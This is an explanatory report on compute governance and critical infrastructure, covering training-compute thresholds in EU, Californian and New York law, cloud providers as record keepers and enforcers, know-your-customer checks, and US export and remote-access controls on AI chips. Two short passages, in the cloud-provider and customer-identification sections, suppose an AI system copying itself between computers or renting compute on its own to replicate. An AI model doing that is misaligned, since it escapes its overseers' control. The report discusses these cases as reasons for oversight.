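# Compute governance for AI trust and security in critical infrastructure

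## What compute governance is and where it meets critical infrastructure

Compute governance is the use of control over computing power to see, check or restrict how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" refers to computing power and to the AI chips, data centres and cloud services that supply it. Governments already subsidise chip factories and restrict exports of advanced chips, and they have required companies to report very large AI projects. Researchers have proposed further measures, including checks on where a chip is and ways to switch it off remotely.

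Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would gravely harm a country, such as power grids, water supply, hospitals and payment networks. Compute governance is relevant to these systems because the largest AI data centres now need as much electricity as a city, and some essential services rely on AI.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. One such calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a computing job in total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 at about $34,000, is the usual reference point.

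Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, as it processes a vast body of data. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) at around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate for any model is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so the true record may be higher.

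Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky estimates that a single chatbot answer takes something like 10¹⁴ FLOP, so one frontier training run uses as much compute as about a trillion answers. Roughly a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so the total compute used for answers is large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that covers only final training runs would therefore miss most of a developer's compute.

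Many developers rent the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which sell computing time in their data centres. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator who wants to know what a leading developer is running can often ask its cloud provider.

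### How much AI compute exists

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million. The method uses the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. Because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, the upper bound of most estimates is about twice the lower bound.

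The industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million of them were running, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to service. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Of all the AI compute delivered since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that inference capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps) grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for compute as a whole.

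### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

The standard case for compute governance comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. Developers make AI from data, algorithms and compute, with skilled people to combine them. Compute matters because models trained with more of it have fairly reliably become more capable. The paper argues that governments can also control compute because it has four properties that the other ingredients lack or have only in part.

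Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in one place, along with cooling equipment, building permits and a large supply of electricity. The paper's example from 2023, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Sites have since grown much larger, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. However, owners may conceal some sites, and an outside view of a building does not show which model is running inside, or whether the work is AI at all. Most AI compute is also outside the largest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI count of more than 60 very large sites with the combined capacity of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of deployed AI compute. The count includes sites still under construction, so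 the share is approximate.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip that is busy with one customer's job cannot do another's at the same time. But once data or algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Model weights have the same weakness, since a thief can take a model by copying the file.

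Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking capacity. Nothing similar exists for talent, where measures such as citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field. However, Epoch AI's wide ranges suggest that compute is much harder to measure for outsiders without access to the chips or sales records.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces, and on fast memory, mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025. Supply chain concentration is the property most likely to erode, because controls give the excluded country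 a reason to build its own industry. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, now has a separate manufacturing chain and supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient, and the finished model, as follows. The ratings are their judgements and not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
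| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The paper argues that regulating AI where people use it, as is done with most products, would be difficult because a single copy of a model runs on fairly little compute. Regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially if the weights are stolen or publicly released. They could monitor only sensitive uses, such as models with access to critical infrastructure, but that would miss harm that starts elsewhere. For example, a water company might vet every model in its own plant and still be attacked with malicious software written by somebody else's model.

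A weakness in the case for compute governance is that compute is only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some specialised models could do serious harm with little compute. The paper accepts both points and does not present compute governance as a complete system of regulation.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues name three things that a government, or a group of governments, could do with this grip on compute.

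Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Officials can learn some of this from public information about who owns large clusters. The paper also discusses reports from cloud providers and developers, an international register of AI chips, and monitoring that would reveal the type of workload (the job a set of chips is running) without exposing its contents.

Allocation means influencing who gets compute and what they use it for. Public programmes in the United States and Britain provide compute to academics, who cannot match the budgets of large companies. A government could also steer compute towards defensive or socially useful projects, or try to slow AI development as a whole.

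Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. For example, a cloud provider could cut off a customer. More ambitious proposals would build the rule into the hardware by limiting how many chips can work together, allowing chips to be disabled remotely, or adding a lock that lets a risky training run start only when several parties agree. The categories overlap, since denying compute to a rule-breaker is both allocation and enforcement.

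Some of these ideas were in pilot use when the paper came out, while others still needed basic research, and the authors disagreed about which were desirable. They warn of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentrated power, and they advise governments to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. A hospital with a modest server room would then fall outside the rules and be affected by them only through its cloud provider.

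### Where compute meets critical infrastructure

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss or breakdown would do "debilitating" harm to the country's security, its economic security, or the health or safety of its public (42 U.S.C. § 5195c, quoted in *The Invisible Backbone* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI). The test is the harm a failure would cause, not size or cost, so a very expensive data centre might not qualify, while a smaller one that keeps hospitals running might.

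AI data centres may themselves be critical infrastructure. The United States has not designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector. ARI argues that it should, partly because only a handful of companies build the models other sectors depend on, so a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. On this view, the data centre, its chips and the model weights it stores all need protection.

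Data centres also draw heavily on the power grid and may strain it. AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, according to Ostrovsky, which is comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that total by adding up the maximum rated power of the chips sold and multiplying by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. AI still accounts for only a few percent of US electricity consumption, less than air conditioning at 12%. The greater difficulty is that demand is growing fast and arrives in very large blocks. The first phase of one Meta site, due by early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, about Seattle's peak demand. If the trend holds, US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of US industry in 2025.

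The effect on prices is less clear. Wholesale electricity in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some industry observers blame the grid operator's faulty forecasts instead.

Finally, essential services may depend on AI compute. ARI notes that banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, and that the energy sector uses it to predict when grid equipment needs maintenance and to spot abnormal events. It is hard to say how much these services depend on AI, because much of ARI's evidence concerns use rather than dependence. For example, it cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week. An official who drafts letters with a chatbot can write them without it, but a bank that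 screens card payments automatically may have no staff to take over. Older, specialised systems may also need so little compute that controls on large data centres would not affect them.

Switching off a data centre during a power shortage relieves the grid, but it could also stop a service that a hospital or a bank needs.

### Trust and security

In this report, trust means evidence that a system is what its owner or supplier says it is. Such evidence might show that a chip is in the declared country, or that a control room is using the model its engineers approved. Security means resistance to theft, sabotage and misuse. A system can have one without the other. Outsiders may have no way to check what a well-guarded data centre runs, and a well-documented model may run on a server that is easy to break into.

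A compute governance measure can improve trust while weakening security. Suppose a government requires every operator of a large AI cluster to report the cluster's location and computing power. Trust improves because officials can compare a company's claims with its filings. But the government now holds a list of the country's most valuable computing sites, and Sastry and colleagues warn that such information may become a prime target for espionage. Whether the requirement makes the country safer depends a good deal on how well the regulator guards the list.

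## Compute thresholds and cloud reporting

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model's developer. Thresholds are practical because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold. Regulators need a way to check the figure the developer gives them, and cloud providers are well placed to help because they keep their own records of what each customer used.

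### Estimating training compute

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it does about two FLOP per parameter (one of the model's weights), a multiplication and an addition. During training, the chips must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about four more FLOP. This gives a simple formula:

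training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. For a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, counting all of them would make the estimate 20 times too high.

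The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, which is commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, 30,000 H100s do about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 98 days.

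Outsiders rarely know the utilisation, yet the same run would take 78 days at 50% and 130 days at 30%. Precision matters too, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. A developer has all these figures and can compare the two methods, but an outsider usually has to guess at least one figure.

### The thresholds now in law

The European Union has the lowest of the three main thresholds. Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The 100-billion-parameter model above falls just short of this threshold, but would exceed it with another 1.7 trillion tokens of training.

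California and New York both set their training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and other major changes to the model. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, uses the same revenue test.

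| Law | Threshold | Main duties of the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its hardware | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
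| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

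There is no equivalent federal law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

These laws affect critical infrastructure indirectly. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer might have to report a blackout that its model caused. The only new protection for a grid operator that uses the model is whatever the developer's testing provides.

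Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is 94 times the EU threshold and more than nine times the American one. If training compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, it will rise tenfold about every 19 months. A fixed threshold will then cover more and more models, including many no longer near the frontier.

### How well compute tracks risk

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that current thresholds are likely to fail.

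Fixed compute thresholds are hard to maintain partly because algorithms become more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after about 27 months, and the Californian law would not cover the newer model.

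Efficiency gains do little harm if a compute threshold is meant to track the most capable models of the day, because the leading developers combine those gains with large amounts of compute. But if the goal is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, a fixed threshold misses more of them each year. Officials could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then cover many smaller developers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends reviewing the threshold regularly in consultation with industry.

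Training compute also doesn't include inference, the compute used to run the model. A model that uses a million tokens to work on a problem needs about 2,000 times as much compute as it would for a 500-token answer, and it may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Egan and Heim exclude inference from their proposal but note that overseeing it might be a future policy tool.

For infrastructure operators, the most serious gap in compute thresholds may be small models. Suppose a water company trains a model with 10 million parameters on a billion sensor readings to control how much chlorine goes into the supply. By the formula above, training takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than a billionth of California's threshold. A single H100 could do it in two and a half minutes. An error in this model could still make people across a town ill. Separate EU rules regulate AI in critical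 infrastructure by its use, whatever the model's size.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. Compute suits this purpose because developers can measure it easily and estimate it in advance. A high threshold also exempts most companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that few organisations can afford to develop frontier models, whose training runs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

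The laws allow for some exceptions and revisions. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, and a developer whose model exceeds that threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

The defence is stronger against false alarms than against misses. Later tests can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, at some cost to the developer, but a dangerous model that stays below it may never be tested. Efficiency gains and heavy use of inference both produce misses, so the filter needs a second source of information, such as incident reports or tests of models that perform unusually well for their size. The chlorine model needs an entirely different kind of regulation.

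### Four roles for cloud providers

The threshold laws rely on developers to report their own compute. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between developers and the regulator, as airlines and banks do in their industries. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some travellers, and banks must look for signs of money laundering. The paper proposes four comparable roles for cloud providers.

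As securers, cloud providers protect model weights, training data and technical secrets from theft and sabotage. Large providers already spend heavily on this, and every developer that rents from them benefits. Governments could require minimum security standards, as the United States does for data centres that hold health records or defence data. Heim and colleagues warn that an attack on a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services across a country. They add that a provider's defences may be useless if the developer's own security is poor.

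As record keepers, cloud providers store high-level information about who used their chips and how much computing they did. Governments could use the totals to follow trends in AI development. The records could also help investigators link chips to a real person or company after an incident. If someone attacked a power company with a model running on rented chips, for example, the provider could show who had opened the account. Heim and colleagues would leave most of these records with the provider unless it found a violation or received a warrant. They think regulators may want advance reports of very large training runs.

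As verifiers, cloud providers check who their customers are and whether the customers' compute use is consistent with what they have told the regulator. A developer might declare that it has no model above the threshold while paying for enough compute to train several.

Providers act as enforcers by limiting or ending a customer's access. They might refuse to host a model that lacks a required licence, or shut down an AI system that was copying itself between computers.

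Cutting off a cloud customer is a more flexible sanction than banning chip sales. Egan and Heim observe that a government cannot recall an exported chip or control its use, but a cloud provider can reduce or suspend a customer's access at any time. The provider can also restore access if a suspicion about the customer proves wrong.

The sanction is riskier when the customer is a developer whose model other organisations depend on. If a provider suspended the whole account, hospitals and banks that had broken no rule would lose access to the model. The outage would affect them in much the same way as the attack that the securer is supposed to prevent. A provider that can tell training from inference could avoid some of this harm by stopping the developer's training run and leaving its public service online. A regulator would still need to know in advance which essential services relied on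 the account.

Another weakness is that some of the largest providers also develop frontier models. Heim and colleagues say the rules should cover companies that run their own data centres, even if those companies call their compute use "internal". But a company such as Google would then be checking its own compute use, which is close to self-reporting, so a regulator would probably need an outside auditor.

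### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, so they know how many chips of each type a customer rents and for how long. That is enough to make a rough estimate of the compute used. The 98-day training run described earlier would appear on the bill as about 70 million H100-hours.

The provider may not know the customer's utilisation, but it can calculate the most compute the customer could have used. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed does about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a customer needs at least 28 million H100-hours to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. With 8-bit numbers, the minimum is about half that. A provider could therefore use bills alone to rule out nearly all its customers as having reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

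Providers also have basic technical data on how their hardware is performing. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could likely use this data to distinguish the training of a large model from large-scale inference without access to the customer's code or data. They list making this method robust to deliberately disguised workloads as an unsolved problem.

Cloud providers currently cannot tell what kind of data a customer is training on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Their records contain a good deal of information about a project's size but very little about its purpose. For example, training a model to design vaccines and training one to attack power stations could produce similar bills.

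Each provider also sees only its own share of a customer's compute, so a developer that rents from several might cross a threshold without any of them noticing. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government, and ask for official guidance on how competitors can share such information without breaking antitrust law.

### Customer identification

Provider records are of little use if the name on the account is false. Under "know your customer" rules, banks must verify a client's identity before providing certain services. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud providers did not have to do this, even for customers who rented the most advanced AI chips.

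Egan and Heim's proposal would apply only to customers whose total compute exceeds a threshold aimed at frontier models. Providers would collect information about these customers, look for signs of fraud and keep records. They would also report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and the government could order providers to deny access. A team in the Commerce Department would design the scheme with industry and enforce it. Egan and Heim also suggest a ban on providing above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

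They oppose a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services because they think American companies would lose business, China would be pushed to develop its own technology or rent elsewhere, and the US government would lose the ability to see what Chinese customers were doing. They also give a less familiar reason for checking identities, which is that an AI system acting on its own might try to rent compute to copy itself, and a provider that requires a real legal entity could stop it.

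The US government took up part of the idea in Executive Order 14110, which called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and for reports when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement this in January 2024. The proposed rule left out domestic customers, whom Egan and Heim had included, but was otherwise much broader than their proposal because its identity checks covered foreign customers regardless of how much compute they used. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. In May 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) still described the cloud as "a largely unregulated channel".

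### Renting American chips from abroad

By then the debate had moved from general oversight of AI to China. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but for years those companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. Tan's examples include INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent, which agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000. At 40% utilisation, INF Tech's chips would take around 18 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which supports Tan's point that they were enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one.

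Congress has tried to give the government clearer powers through the *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would extend export control law to "remote access", meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The law would apply when the Commerce Secretary determined that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill would let Commerce write rules and punish violators, but would not itself ban any rental. Commerce would first have to inform two congressional committees, but would not need their approval.

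An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. PolicySoup's page of the same name still listed it there in August. In December the House added three chip bills to its annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three it names.

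A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June 2026. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill would help mainly with providers that already wanted to cooperate.

The Commerce Department has meanwhile acted under its existing powers. In August 2026 it was studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November it issued a rule that took effect on the 19th. The rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around the controls through "data centers in third countries", according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

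Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

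"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Under the rule, data centres that share work as a single system count together towards the limit.

This threshold measures capacity at one time, whereas the AI Act and the state laws add up compute over a training run. It is also far stricter, because 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 13 months to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. INF Tech's cluster, which is small by frontier standards, would be about seven times over the limit.

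The new rule leaves out data centres inside the United States. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, so the department has few tools to restrict what happens to the chips afterwards. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that American data centres supply about 13% of China's remote access to US chips. ByteDance accounts for most of that. The group expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips in the United States by the end of 2026, though the range is very wide, from 10,000 to 200,000. Some of those chips may be unrelated to Chinese AI development, since ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business.

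Tan warned before the rule came out that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both routes. Whether that is desirable depends partly on how much Washington learns from the rentals. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and Tan suggests that this may give them insight into Chinese AI development, though how much is unclear to outsiders. Chinese companies seem to prefer renting elsewhere, which suggests that they take the possibility of such collection seriously.

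The argument for tighter control is that renting chips defeats the purpose of restricting them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, although he called remote access a feature of the earlier policy, not a loophole. Tan identifies several drawbacks to tighter control. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025, or speed up its own chip production. The United States would also lose a threat it could hold in reserve. These are reasons for caution, but remote access could still be harmful.

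Limits on compute rental may reduce the compute a hostile state can use to develop tools for attacking infrastructure operators. These limits do not address models that are already trained or attackers who need little compute.

### Privacy and the burden on small firms

Any reporting scheme gives the government information about private computing. Heim and colleagues think the privacy problem is manageable because frontier training involves a small number of companies, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals far more than firms. That argument holds only if the scheme stays narrow. The January 2024 proposal would have collected names and contact details from ordinary foreign customers who posed no conceivable frontier risk. Heim and colleagues warn that some measures then under discussion might be too broad.

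Reporting can also expose companies' secrets. A record of chip-hours can reveal when a developer has begun a major training run, and the cloud provider holding the record may sell a competing model. Foreign customers also worry about American surveillance. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, including to public bodies. A European health service, for example, might accept identity checks but object to a foreign government learning how it uses cloud computing.

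A high threshold would exempt small customers from most duties. A hospital that rented 64 H100s and ran them at peak 16-bit speed for a year would use about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of the American ones. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, its provider could tell from the bill that no further checks were needed.

Compliance is harder for small providers, because a new data-centre business may have to build the compliance department that large cloud companies already have. The November 2026 rule could affect a facility that serves Chinese customers and has about $26 million worth of H100s at the chip's release price. Its owner must find out who ultimately controls each of those customers, which Tan notes can be difficult when shell companies are involved. The government may not be much help, because official audits cited by Tan found that the Bureau of Industry and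 Security was already stretched by its work on physical exports.

If the checks become too expensive, some foreign data centres may buy Chinese chips instead, although China has few to export now. As a compromise, Tan suggests applying strict identity checks to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, auditing customers who exceed a compute threshold, and examining licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. This would burden small providers much less than a limit of 760 H100s, but it would let through clusters the size of INF Tech's.

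## Export licences for AI chips

An export licence is a government's permission to send a product to a buyer abroad. The United States requires one for powerful AI chips when the destination or the buyer raises a security concern. In November 2026, it extended the system to rented chips. The aim is to limit rival states' computing power, above all China's, including what they could use to develop tools for attacking infrastructure.

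### How a licence works

Officials sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines speed and bit length and is also used to set the limit on rentals. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because it processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast. Since October 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have faced the strictest controls. Some chips with lower scores also need a licence if their performance is high for their area, because buyers could otherwise match the power of a restricted chip by using more small ones.

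TPP does not measure how quickly a chip reads its memory, which matters for inference because the chip has to keep rereading the model's weights as it generates an answer. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) therefore lets American companies apply to sell a chip to China on easier terms only if it is below limits on both TPP and memory speed. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, is below both limits, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are above both.

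| | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20, designed for China | about 2,400 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| *Limit in the January 2026 rule* | *21,000* | *6,500* |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

Whoever ships or transfers an AI chip must apply for the licence, such as Nvidia, a foreign dealer who sends the chip on to another country, or an owner who passes it to someone else in the same country. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, and the United States claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Licence requirements depend on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination, so chips sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary need a licence even if its data centre is outside China.

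The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on export licence applications with other agencies. It normally refuses applications subject to a "presumption of denial" and weighs those subject to "case-by-case review" on their merits. The January 2026 rule moved the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau.

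The rule also sets conditions. The applicant must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers. Total shipments of a chip model to China and Macau cannot exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The buyer must check its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) explain that this testing brings chips from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

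BIS also enforces the controls, partly through sanctions such as the Entity List. It added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list in November 2026 amid suspicions that AI chips were reaching China, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). But the bureau is already stretched, and Tang and Tran add that the H200 conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China, where the buyer named on the licence may not be the real user.

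Politics also affects licensing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. BIS announced that the November rule on rented chips was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

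### US policy since October 2022

The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022, covering chips that had both a high processing score and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links, and sold them to China until BIS dropped the link-speed test a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but is still useful for inference because its memory is faster. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July.

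In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the rule would also have placed controls on the unpublished weights of closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026.

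The January 2026 rule opened the Chinese market to the H200, but Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing also required its own import licences, and it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

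Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in its third quarter. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The licence route remained open. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

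Many in Congress disagree. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), the text takes language from three chip bills: the AI Overwatch Act; the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after export; and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

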